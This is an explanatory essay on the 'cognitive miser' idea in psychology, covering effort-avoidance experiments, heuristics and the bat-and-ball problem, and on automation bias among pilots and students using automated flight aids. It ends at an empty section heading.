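# The cognitive miser and automated aids: do people take mental shortcuts when a machine offers an answer?

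## What does it mean to call people cognitive misers?

In social psychology, a cognitive miser is a person who spends as little mental effort as a task allows. The psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor popularized the phrase in their 1984 textbook *Social Cognition*, using it to describe how people judge one another quickly, from a few cues, with help from stereotypes and rules of thumb. In the 1990s, researchers in aviation psychology applied the idea to people who work with machines. They used the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists have meant more than one thing by "cognitive miser", and that ambiguity carries over to the researchers' proposal.

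### The bat and the ball

The usual illustration is a short arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball, and the task is to find the ball's price. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so 2b + 1.00 = 1.10 and b = 0.05.

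The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick mentioned the bat-and-ball problem in a 2002 chapter. Almost everyone they asked was at first inclined to answer 10 cents. In a passage quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), they suggest this is because the total "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents", and the smaller amount seems a plausible price for the ball.

Kahneman distinguished two kinds of thinking. Intuitive thinking, or System 1, is fast and automatic and takes little effort. Deliberate thinking, or System 2, is slow, step-by-step and effortful. On this account, System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents, and people accept it without using System 2 to work out the sum. They have used a heuristic, a mental shortcut for reaching a judgment from part of the available information. In this case, they ignore the word "more" and treat a bat that costs $1.00 more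 than the ball as a bat that costs $1.00.

Kahneman and Frederick called the underlying process attribute substitution. When something is hard to judge, people judge something related and easier instead, usually without noticing. They proposed that this happens when the answer is not readily available, a related answer comes to mind easily, and the person fails to notice the substitution. The last condition involves effort, because noticing the substitution takes deliberate thinking.

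### From naive scientist to cognitive miser

For much of the twentieth century, social psychologists had a more flattering view of people. Attribution theory, which grew out of a 1958 book by Fritz Heider, studied how people explain behavior. It treated the ordinary observer as a naive scientist who gathers evidence and reasons about causes. In Harold Kelley's version, which *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire* summarizes, an observer who sees a man shout at a waiter asks three questions. Has he shouted at waiters before? Does he shout in many other settings? Would most people have kept their voices down? If all three answers are yes, the observer attributes the shouting to something in the man, such as a bad temper.

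People did not reason this way very consistently. Edward Jones and Victor Harris found in 1967 that observers attributed behavior to a person's character or beliefs even when an outside cause was obvious. Their participants read essays and attributed the opinions to the writer, even though they knew that someone else had chosen the side. Psychologists named this pattern the fundamental attribution error and went on to find similar errors. According to Hogg and Vaughan (2010), in *Social thinking*, research by the late 1970s suggested that people were either very poor scientists with limited mental capacity, or irrational and self-interested, or both.

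An alternative already existed outside social psychology. In 1955 Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, proposed replacing what he called the "global rationality of economic man". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his aim of replacing it with a kind of rational behavior that fits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. Simon's decision maker searches until a good enough option turns up, rather than comparing every option and picking the best. Someone who decides this way isn't necessarily a cognitive miser, because a person with limited computing power may still use all of it.

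Amos Tversky and Kahneman then demonstrated particular shortcuts in experiments. In a 1973 study, they gave people a personality sketch of a fictional graduate student, Tom W. One group rated how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each of nine fields. Another group rated how likely he was to be studying each field, and a third estimated how many students each field had. A sound judgment of likelihood has to account for the size of each field, especially when the sketch is vague and unreliable. But the second group judged likelihood by resemblance, and its ratings matched the first group's almost perfectly.

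Fiske and Taylor combined these ideas and applied them to how people perceive others. Looking back on that work in *Social Cognition evolves*, Fiske and Taylor (2020) describe the miser as someone "saving scarce on-line processing capacity by taking shortcuts". Their early experiments illustrate the idea. In one, observers watched the same conversation between two people from different seats, and each thought the speaker they faced had influenced it more. In another, observers of a discussion remembered that a woman had made a certain comment but not which woman, because they had linked the comment to a category. For her dissertation, Fiske timed how long people looked at photographs of 16 individuals whose behavior ranged from friendly to unfriendly and from responsible to irresponsible. People looked longest at the negative and extreme cases and gave them the most weight in their impressions.

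Most accounts credit the 1984 textbook with first using the phrase, but Hogg and Vaughan credit Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, writing in 1980. Taylor also seems to have used it before the textbook. Psychologists commonly trace the cognitive miser to a chapter she published in 1981, which Mussweiler, Michels and Weiss cite for the simpler claim that humans have limited resources for processing information. The textbook made the phrase the name of a general model of the social thinker.

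### Too little capacity, or too little willingness?

The phrase "cognitive miser" is used to make two different claims. One is that people can hold and process only so much at once, so they have to simplify. The other is that people could think more than they do but are unwilling to. Only the second fits the ordinary meaning of "miser", someone who has money but won't spend it. Moskowitz (2005), in *Dual-Process Models*, lists limited capacity and a preference for thinking less as separate reasons for shallow judgment. Many other writers shift between the two claims.

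The two claims lead to different predictions. If people take shortcuts because they lack the capacity to do more, extra time and fewer competing tasks should make them thorough, and a reward for accuracy will do little for people already at their limit. If they take shortcuts because they dislike effort, the shortcuts should persist even when there is plenty of time, and a large enough reward should reduce them.

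It is widely accepted that people's mental capacity is limited. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, plus or minus two, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes later estimates as low as four. The claim that people are also unwilling to make mental effort is more contentious, and experiments on effort avoidance set out to test it.

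Fiske and Taylor's wording mainly supports the reading that cognitive misers are short of capacity rather than unwilling to think. People are "limited in their capacity to process information", they wrote in the textbook, and for that reason they "take shortcuts whenever they can". The conclusion goes further than the premise allows, because limited capacity explains why people take shortcuts when they are stretched, but not why they would take one at every opportunity. Fiske and Taylor's later history of the field strengthens the capacity reading. They recall that early research on social cognition "dispensed with motivation" as a matter of strategy, to find out how much purely cognitive explanations could account for. Unwillingness is a motive, so a model that left motives out on purpose can hardly have been a theory of unwillingness. The photograph experiment also fits this reading, since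 its participants held effort back from the dull cases and used it on the informative ones, which is closer to managing a limited resource than to being unwilling to use it.

Later authors gave the phrase its harsher meaning. Kahneman wrote in 2011, as quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, that many people "find cognitive effort at least mildly unpleasant" and avoid it as far as they can. The psychologists Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich defined miserliness as an unwillingness to go beyond the default, heuristic answer and put in the effort a problem requires. The meaning of "heuristic" has shifted in the same direction. Simon defined heuristics in 1990 as "methods for arriving at satisfactory solutions with modest amounts of computation". Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) take this definition to suggest that people seek to reduce effort, and they base their own account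 of heuristics on that idea. But people can use a method that needs only modest computation without wanting to do as little as possible.

Formal models can leave the matter open while using the same vocabulary. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), a theoretical paper on choice, takes the cognitive-miser theory to assert that individuals tend to exert minimal effort, and derives from it the view that people rely on System 1 unless System 2 steps in. A number α stands for how often that happens. Each option x also has a weight w(x), which is larger the more salient or familiar the option is, and 1/w(x) serves as the mental cost of selecting it. The chance that a person chooses x is then roughly

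α × (the chance of choosing x by deliberate thinking) + (1 − α) × w(x) / (the sum of the weights of all the options).

In the model, a miser is someone with a low α. A person's α would be low whether they were unable to deliberate more often or did not care to, so even if the model fit people's choices well, we could not tell from the fit which explanation was right.

The bat-and-ball problem looks like a clear case of unwillingness to think, since it requires only school arithmetic. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined it with two similar puzzles into the Cognitive Reflection Test, and described what the test measures as the "ability or disposition" to reflect and to resist the first response that comes to mind. This description leaves open whether people who score low are unable to reflect or just not inclined to. Toplak and her colleagues favored disposition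 and interpreted low scores as a sign of miserliness.

Later studies cast doubt on the idea that people fail Frederick's test simply because they decline to think. Frederick had noticed that some people who do badly on the test can solve problems of the same form that have no tempting wrong answer. For example, if a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, then the bagel costs 12 cents. Success on such problems would suggest that people can do the arithmetic but fail to use it on the test. But when Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde and Jean-Baptiste Van der Henst tried problems of this kind in 2009, 58% of the answers were wrong, so the arithmetic itself seems to be an obstacle for many people. Also, if wrong answers came from people who declined to think, they should be noticeably faster than right ones. *Slower is not always better* (2017) analyzed response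 times and found only a limited role for miserly thinking in performance on the test.

In 2023, Andrew Meyer and Frederick returned to the problem in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, which reports 59 studies with more than 72,000 participants. The wrong intuition often survived whatever further reflection the researchers could induce. Many people stood by it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Saving effort is a poor explanation for this, because the researchers had already done the arithmetic and shown them the result. A wrong answer of 10 cents therefore shows that someone relied on an intuition, but not why they did. Likewise, when an operator accepts a wrong answer from a machine, the error alone will not show why the operator relied on it.

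### The motivated tactician

Fiske and Taylor themselves came to find the cognitive miser unsatisfactory, and in 2020 they described it as "a bit bloodless, lacking motivation and context." In the 1991 edition of their textbook, they replaced it with the motivated tactician, a thinker who "has multiple cognitive strategies available" and chooses among them according to goals, motives and needs. The tactician takes shortcuts in some situations and analyzes carefully in others. Psychologists could therefore take it as given that people use shortcuts and ask when they do so.

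How much thought people put into judging someone depends on what is at stake for them. In the model that Fiske developed with Steven Neuberg, a shopper sizes up a cashier by sex, race and age and stops there, because that is good enough for buying groceries. If the cashier turns out to be a friend of a friend, or does not fit the category, the shopper looks more closely and begins to form an impression of the cashier as an individual. Marilynn Brewer's model, which Moskowitz describes, starts earlier, with a rapid and unconscious decision about whether the other person matters at all, as a mugger does and a stranger passing on a subway platform does not. People also think harder about someone whose cooperation they need.

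Circumstances matter as well as motives. Moskowitz names several that limit what a person can do: many tasks at once, a deadline, and a complex task. The newer model thus keeps the claim about capacity, as one influence on the choice of strategy. In her work on power, Fiske argued that bosses are prone to stereotype their subordinates partly because they control the resources and have little need to know them as individuals, and partly because there are too many subordinates to attend to fully. The first reason concerns motive and the second capacity, but the resulting behavior looks the same from outside.

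In the tactician model, more effort does not always make people more accurate. People can work hard to defend a stereotype or a mistaken belief, and Moskowitz remarks that rationalization is often quite effortful. Fiske and Taylor allowed for this in 1991 when they wrote that the tactician sometimes chooses "in the interests of speed or self-esteem". A person may thus take a shortcut for reasons other than saving effort. The tactician model is also harder to refute than the miser model, because whatever people do, researchers can always say afterwards that they were motivated to do it. Researchers can test the model only if they fix the stakes, the time and the competing tasks beforehand and predict which of them should lead people to think more carefully.

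People also differ lastingly in how much they seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. In 1982, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published a 34-item questionnaire to measure it, and most later studies use an 18-item version. Respondents rate how well statements describe them. One of the five statements in a short form that appears in *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces* is "I prefer complex to simple problems", rated from 1 (completely false) to 5 (completely true). That study treats a high score as the reverse of cognitive miserliness, which is appealing because the statements concern enjoyment of thinking rather than skill at it. However, the scores don't fully separate the two, since they are self-reported and correlate to some degree with verbal intelligence. High scorers also make mistakes. After learning a list with words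 such as "table" and "legs", they are more likely than others to remember "chair", which was not on the list, apparently because they have thought more about how the words are connected.

### From people to machines

An automated aid is a machine that detects events, recommends actions or answers questions while a person makes the final decision. One example is a cockpit warning system that lights a red lamp when it detects an engine fire. Its reliability is the share of cases in which it is right, so if the lamp is correctly on or off in 98 of 100 cases, the system is 98% reliable. The pilot also has gauges that show the engine's temperature and pressure independently of the lamp. Checking means comparing the aid's output with independent evidence, such as these gauges, before acting on it, and it takes a few seconds and some attention. How easily the pilot can spare them depends on workload,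 the total demand that concurrent tasks place on attention and effort. Workload is low on a quiet stretch of cruise and high during an approach in bad weather, with a controller on the radio and a checklist half finished. A pilot who shuts down an engine without looking at the gauges may have had no attention left for them during the approach, but would have had enough in cruise.

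## Do people avoid mental effort when they can?

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed from research on physical work that people avoid mental effort, but they rarely tested the assumption. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", which held that an animal that can get the same reward in two ways gradually learns to choose the less laborious one. Experiments on physical exertion supported the law, and other writers extended it to thinking by analogy. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) reviewed this literature and found no direct test of whether the law applies to mental effort.

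Everyday examples don't show whether people avoid mental effort itself, because the easier way to solve a problem is usually also quicker and less prone to error. Someone who takes it may just want to finish sooner or be right more often. A fair test needs two options that differ, as far as possible, only in mental demand.

### Two decks of cards

Kool and his colleagues showed 43 people two decks of cards and had them draw 500 cards, choosing a deck each time. Each card had a colored number on it. If the number was blue, the participant said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck, the color matched the previous card's 90% of the time, so people could mostly repeat the same task. In the other, it matched 10% of the time, so they had to keep switching. The researchers did not mention this difference. On average, participants drew from the easier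 deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

The researchers had told everyone that the session would last an hour however fast they worked, so choosing the easy deck would not let them leave early. Participants were not simply doing what they thought the experimenters wanted either, since the 12 who had not noticed any difference between the decks still chose the easy one 71% of the time. To rule out a wish to avoid mistakes, Kool and colleagues looked at the 14 people who had made proportionally more errors on the easy deck, and found that they chose it 80% of the time. This check is weaker than it looks because errors were rare, under 3% of trials on either deck, so a person who hardly touched the hard deck could easily have made none there. The comparison therefore partly picked out people who were avoiding the hard deck anyway.

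A later experiment in the series controlled for errors better. Sixteen people checked subtraction problems, choosing between a source whose problems required carrying a digit and one whose problems did not. They chose the easier source 73% of the time, and still chose it 62% of the time when the researchers counted only choices made before the first mistake in each run.

In another experiment, people gave up time to avoid effort. Players filled or cleared a board of 88 squares, a few at a time, and won by completing either goal. In many games the board changed partway through, so that a player who had been filling it might now finish sooner by clearing it. Changing goals took thought because players had to reverse which key went with which color. When one direction was plainly slower, unpaid players took it 43% of the time if they were already heading that way, compared with 34% at the start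 of a game. In a second group, who earned 1 or 10 cents per completed game, players took the slower direction 32% of the time if they were already heading that way and 30% at the start, too close to tell apart. A small payment was enough to get people to switch, though ten cents worked no better than one.

The basic result has held up. Other studies, including *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, have reused the task. In the largest of them, *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the low-demand option 65% of the time. *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* used a different pair of tasks, one following a color cue and the other judging quantities, and found a stronger preference, with 87% of choices going to the easier task. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2026) found that people also preferred pairs of gambles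 that were easier to compare. They used pupil size to measure effort. Pupils usually widen when people think hard, but in this study they widened more for the easy pairs.

Limited ability can't be the whole reason people avoid mental effort. If it were, less able people would avoid it most. One of Kool's experiments fits that pattern, since people who were slower at switching between tasks later avoided switching more. But among the 811 people, those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), perhaps because they worked out sooner which option was easier.

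### The price of a harder task

In most of the deck experiments, people lost nothing by choosing the easier option. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, tested the stronger claim that people will give something up for it by measuring how much money they would forgo. They used a memory task called the N-back, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. When N is 1, participants have to remember only one letter, but when N is 4 they have to remember the last four in order and update them every few seconds.

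After practicing each level, participants chose between repeating the 1-back for $1.00 and a harder level for $2.00. If they chose the harder task, the offer for the easy one rose to $1.50, and if they chose the easy task, it fell to $0.50. Each later adjustment was half the size of the one before, so after six choices the easy offer was close to the amount at which the person had no preference. Participants then had to repeat the task they had chosen in one of these decisions, picked at random, and their pay depended on keeping up their effort rather than on getting the answers right.

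On average, adults aged 18 to 30 valued $2.00 for the 4-back the same as $0.98 for the 1-back, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. Adults aged 63 to 88 valued the same offer at only $0.40 for the 1-back. The value of the offer fell as N rose, even after Westbrook and colleagues allowed for people's accuracy and speed at each level. Ability does not fully explain the age gap. Older people did about as well on the 3-back as younger people did on the 4-back, but they valued the offer to do it less.

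Some participants took the easy task at every opportunity, while others never did. Those who gave up less money tended to score higher on need for cognition, but the trait accounted for only about 10% of the variation. The procedure was also biased toward finding that people avoid effort, because it never let anyone choose harder work for less pay. Someone who found the 1-back dull enough to accept that trade had no way to show it. A later study reports such a preference in its title, *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*.

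### What a stereotype saves

Both sets of experiments asked people to choose between tasks. The original idea of the cognitive miser was about shortcuts within a task, where people use stereotypes to judge others. In *Stereotypes as energy-saving devices*, Macrae, Milne and Bodenhausen (1994) tested whether such shortcuts free up attention. Participants read lists of traits describing several people and formed an impression of each, while a recording about the geography and economy of Indonesia played in the background. Some also saw a label with each name, such as "doctor" or "skinhead". Those participants remembered more of the traits that matched the labels. They also did better on a surprise quiz about Indonesia, answering about nine of 20 questions correctly, compared with about seven for the others.

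The labels had the same effect in a second study, where they appeared too briefly for participants to see them consciously. In a third, the researchers measured spare attention by having participants react to a signal while forming their impressions, and again found that participants had more attention to spare when they were given labels.

These results establish that stereotypes save mental resources, but they are weaker evidence that people use stereotypes in order to save them. Participants could not have decided to use a label they did not know they had seen. They were also doing two tasks at once, and they put the attention they saved into the other task. This fits people who are short of mental capacity, and is hard to explain by a simple wish to do as little as possible.

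### Does thinking feel unpleasant?

People might avoid effort because it feels bad. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which people did a task and then filled in a short questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. They rated their effort (how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance) and their frustration (how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt). The analysis covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people, including surgeons, fighter pilots and students. When the average effort rating for a task was one point higher on a 100-point scale, the average frustration rating was 0.85 points higher.

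David and colleagues examined 15 features of the tasks and participants, including education, feedback and how much control people had over the work. Only the continent made a significant difference to the link, which was weaker in Asia but still clear. They concluded that mental effort is inherently aversive. However, most of the tasks were not especially unpleasant, with an average frustration rating of about 35 out of 100.

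Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, call that conclusion premature. They argue that the effort question measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely someone thinks. They also doubt that the studies included thinking people had chosen to do, for which theories of intrinsic motivation predict the opposite relationship. The first objection is especially strong because many of the 170 studies tested equipment or software. A badly designed control panel makes people work harder and annoys them, so both ratings go up even if thinking itself is pleasant.

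Other studies separate the two feelings. In *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, effort was associated with negative feelings when the task demanded it and with positive feelings when people chose to give it. *Mental effort and discomfort* tracked effort and discomfort during a memory task and found that they only partly rose and fell together. Discomfort predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task, but effort did not. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that demanding tasks tend to be frustrating, but weaker evidence that thinking causes the frustration.

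### Do people notice the shortcut?

Kahneman and Frederick's explanation of the bat-and-ball problem assumes that people don't notice the substitution. Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé tested this in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013). They wrote a second version that stated the price of one item, so that the tempting subtraction gave the correct answer. People solved both versions and rated their confidence in each answer. Those who gave the tempting wrong answer to the original problem were less confident in it than in their answer to the second version.

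If people were wholly unaware of the substitution, their confidence should have been the same in both cases. The paper's conclusion, given in its subtitle, is that "cognitive misers are no happy fools". We can hardly accuse people of being unwilling to think further if they never suspect a mistake and so have no reason to, but those who answer despite a doubt have had at least some reason to look again.

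But a drop in confidence is only a weak sign of doubt. The original problem is worded more awkwardly than the control, which may make people less sure of their answer even if they sense nothing wrong with it. People can also doubt an answer without knowing where the mistake lies. Any unease Meyer and Frederick's participants felt was often too faint or too vague to move them from 10 cents. The finding does rule out the idea that people are always oblivious, but it leaves open whether those who felt a doubt were unwilling to pursue it or didn't know how.

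### The effort paradox

Many people choose mental effort, for example by playing chess. In 2018, Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola used the term "effort paradox" for the way people avoid effort but also seek it out and value things more for having worked for them. Bijleveld, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, accepts the second half of the paradox. In an article from Radboud University, he says that generative AI can spare people a lot of annoying brainwork, but that the results will be less rewarding because they took so little effort.

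Learning may be part of the explanation. In a 1979 experiment that David and her colleagues describe, Robert Eisenberger's team rewarded five rats for running back and forth in an alley five times and another five for doing so once. The first group later worked harder at an unrelated task, pressing a lever. Eisenberger argued that when effort has repeatedly led to reward, effort itself becomes somewhat rewarding. But his review of such studies dealt with behavior, so it can't show whether the rats, or people with a similar history, come to enjoy the work.

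Some people choose effort even when it earns them nothing. A quarter of the participants in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task* kept sorting numbers when it earned them no extra money. In a questionnaire afterwards, they gave reasons such as finding the task interesting, wanting to stay in practice and not wanting to sit idle until the next trial. Others who choose a hard task may not find it hard. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* found that most people strongly preferred the easier of two tasks, but some sometimes chose the harder one, especially as the reward rose. How often they chose it depended on how much it slowed them down.

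Kool and his colleagues reply by comparing the crossword enthusiast to a weight lifter, who feels the weight as much as anyone but gets something out of lifting it. David and her colleagues similarly think people enjoy chess despite the effort, not because of it. This kind of explanation could fit any result, since one can always point to a hidden reward after the fact. Kool's team answer that their hypothesis still predicts that people should choose the easier option when the other rewards are equal, and people did so in the card deck experiments. The number sorters are harder to explain, but their alternative to effort was sitting with nothing to do, and boredom is unpleasant too.

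### When less thinking works better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that taking a mental shortcut often doesn't make people's answers worse, because a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one. One of his examples comes from a 2008 study by Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim on how shops decide which past customers are still worth sending catalogs to. Managers at a clothing retailer looked only at the time since a customer's last purchase, and counted anyone who had bought nothing for nine months as lost. The researchers compared this rule with a statistical model that also used how often each customer had bought. The rule classified 83% of customers correctly and the model 75%.

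A rule that ignores information can win because the future is uncertain and data are limited. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they would change if the method had learned from a different sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. Suppose a crude rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1. Its error apart from noise is the bias squared plus the variance, or 9 + 1 = 10. A flexible model might have no bias but a variance of 16, because it fits chance patterns in a small sample. The crude rule is then the better predictor despite its bias.

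Gigerenzer's argument implies that if a person uses little information and does well, we can't infer laziness from how little they used. But the argument applies only to predictions under uncertainty, and with enough data the flexible model would predict better than the rule. It doesn't apply to the bat-and-ball problem, where arithmetic always gives the right answer. And even if a rule is accurate, a person may still have adopted it to save trouble.

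Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths make a different defense. In their 2020 account of "resource rationality", a shortcut may be less accurate than careful thought and still be the best use of a limited mind. On this view, a person should pick the mental strategy with the largest value of

expected reward from the answer − expected cost of the thinking.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $1. A quick guess is right 70% of the time, a minute's thought 90% and two minutes' thought 93%. If each minute of thinking costs the equivalent of 10 cents, guessing is worth 70 cents on average, one minute of thought is worth 90 − 10 = 80 cents, and two minutes are worth 93 − 20 = 73 cents. The best policy is to think for one minute and accept being wrong one time in ten. If a correct answer is worth only 20 cents, guessing is better, because it yields 14 cents on average and a minute's thought yields 8.

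A researcher could explain any lapse by assuming that thinking took enough effort. The theory can be tested only when that effort is estimated independently of the behavior being explained, for instance from the time a strategy takes or from a separate measurement like Westbrook's. Even then, the theory sets a standard for how much people should think, and they may think too little or too much.

The theory also blurs the distinction between being unable to think more and being unwilling to. In 2013, Robert Kurzban and his colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort reflects opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. If that is right, thinking feels effortful because capacity is limited, and attention given to one problem is unavailable for others. Reluctance to think would then be a consequence of limited capacity rather than a competing explanation. This would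 also fit Macrae's findings, since the participants had something else to listen to.

### Avoidance as a matter of price

People do not always choose the mentally easier option, and small rewards can make them more willing to exert effort. Kool's participants kept drawing from the hard deck about a third of the time, and a few cents per game removed most of their reluctance to switch goals on the board. Westbrook's participants would do the 4-back if it paid enough more than the easier task. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle*, a review concerned mainly with exercise, similarly concludes from the wider evidence that people are not inherently lazy but weigh effort against its benefits.

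Effort takes more off the value of a large reward than a small one. In a second experiment, Westbrook's team offered either $1 or $5 for the hardest level, the 3-back. The effort reduced the value of the $1 offer to participants by about $0.40 and that of the $5 offer by $1.93, close to two-fifths of each. Raising the reward therefore makes hard work more attractive, but by less than it would if effort took the same dollar amount off every offer. How much people value a reward may also depend on who gets it. In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, participants valued a reward more after working for it if the money was their own, and less if it went to someone else.

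The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the cognitive miser. Other things being equal, most people prefer the less demanding option, but they will do the demanding one when it pays enough or interests them. The direct tests all used tasks set by an experimenter that mattered little to anyone, and they mostly measured how much time or money people would give up to avoid effort. They did not test whether people will accept a wrong answer to save themselves the effort of finding the right one when the mistake has serious consequences. A pilot who can rely on a warning lamp or check a row of gauges faces that choice. If pilots weigh effort as Kool's and Westbrook's participants did, they should check the gauges more often when a mistake would be more serious, and less often when checking takes more work.

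## What do operators do when an automated aid is wrong?

In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed that people who work with automated systems are cognitive misers too. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes cockpit computers that already flew the aircraft, calculated fuel-efficient routes, diagnosed malfunctions, and recommended or carried out decisions. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed for such aids to reduce human error. Mosier and Skitka suspected that the aids would also cause new kinds of error, because someone who already has an answer may not bother to look for the evidence.

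### The hypothesis and its predictions

Mosier and Skitka called this tendency automation bias. It means using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001, *A Framework of Automation Use*). A cue can be a lit lamp, a message on a screen, or the absence of a message.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alert has sounded, although the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation despite other available evidence against it, for instance by shutting down a healthy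 engine because a message reports a fire. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias if a pilot followed a faulty instruction and nothing else in the cockpit conflicted with it.

A December 1995 crash recounted by Dzindolet and colleagues shows how small the shortcut can be. The crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending through a mountain valley toward Cali, Colombia, and typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer. The computer listed the matching beacons. Out of habit, the crew picked the top one, which this time was at Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft began to turn around and flew into a mountain. The crew was not necessarily saving effort, since people also act out of habit when they are trying hard.

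That difficulty runs through the whole subject, partly because the definition of automation bias includes an explanation of the errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the term in *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots, as the omission and commission errors that result from using cues as a replacement for vigilance. But an operator can make the same commission error either by never looking at the gauges or by looking and believing the computer anyway.

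Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick wrote in 1999 that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort" (quoted in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). This is the harsher reading of the cognitive miser, in which people could think more but would rather not. From the start, though, Mosier and Skitka also suggested that people may rely too much on a machine because they treat it as an authority or feel that it shares responsibility for the task.

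If operators follow the machine to save effort, they should look at less of the other evidence once it has supplied an answer. They should look less often when looking is laborious, as when a reading takes several steps to call up, and more often when being right matters more to them. The job should also feel easier, or they should do better at something else, as Macrae's participants did when stereotype labels left them more attention for a recording about Indonesia. A drop in looking would not by itself favor the miser hypothesis, since someone who regards the computer as an expert would look less too. Evidence that operators look less when looking takes more effort, or that following the machine makes the job feel easier or improves their other work, is harder to explain in other ways.

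### Eighty students and a hundred events

People miss things on gauges even when no computer is helping them, so Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) first had to show that omission errors are related to automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* did this by giving the same simulated flights to people with an automated aid and people without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

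Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The screen had four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a circle centered on a symbol for the aircraft. This task was continuous and took the most attention. In another, the aircraft crossed a map, and the student pressed a button whenever it passed a red or blue triangle, as if radioing its position to a control tower. A third part held gauges. The student had to press the matching button when a gauge entered its red zone, or a reset button when three gauges did so at once. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. The triangles and gauges together produced 100 events, about one every 40 seconds.

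Half of the students had an automated aid, which displayed messages in the fourth part of the screen that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events and give bad advice, but told them that the gauges and the map were always right. The other students had no aid.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It did not report six of them, and on the other six it gave a directive that contradicted the gauges or the map, such as a message to respond to a gauge that was still in its normal range.

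The best feature of the design is that students were told the gauges were perfectly accurate. In a real cockpit, a pilot who trusts the computer over a gauge may have reason to think the gauge is broken. These students had no such reason, and every aided student correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges and map were accurate. Checking also took little effort, since students only had to look at another part of the same screen.

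Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, or 41%. Unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student did not respond at all, so pressing the wrong button did not count. The aided students also obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong directives on average, or 65%. (At one point Skitka's report gives 65% as the aided students' accuracy on the unreported events. Her own averages make it 59%, which agrees with the 41% error rate that Aviation Today took from the journal article.)

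Students differed a great deal. Of the 39 aided students in the analysis, nine obeyed all six wrong directives, while ten obeyed two or fewer, including only one who obeyed none. If people generally tend to rely on the machine instead of checking for themselves, about a quarter of this small group mostly overcame that tendency.

The journal article's abstract says that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over the whole session the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The averages in Skitka's report allow a breakdown:

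| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Reported nothing | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is the unaided students' total minus the other two figures. It is close to a perfect score because these students received no wrong advice. The aid's users therefore made about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong, for a net gain of five.

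Skitka remarks that students who had the aid performed at almost exactly its level of reliability, 88% across all the events. They relied on it heavily but did not always follow it. They caught nearly six of its 12 failures and got about five responses wrong when its advice was correct, and these effects happened to nearly cancel out.

The omission result is strong evidence that having an aid changes what people notice. Both groups faced the same events on the same gauges, so general inattention or hard-to-read gauges can't explain the difference. The commission result has no comparison group, because a person without an aid has no directive to obey. It shows how often these students followed wrong advice under these conditions.

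### Where did the saved effort go?

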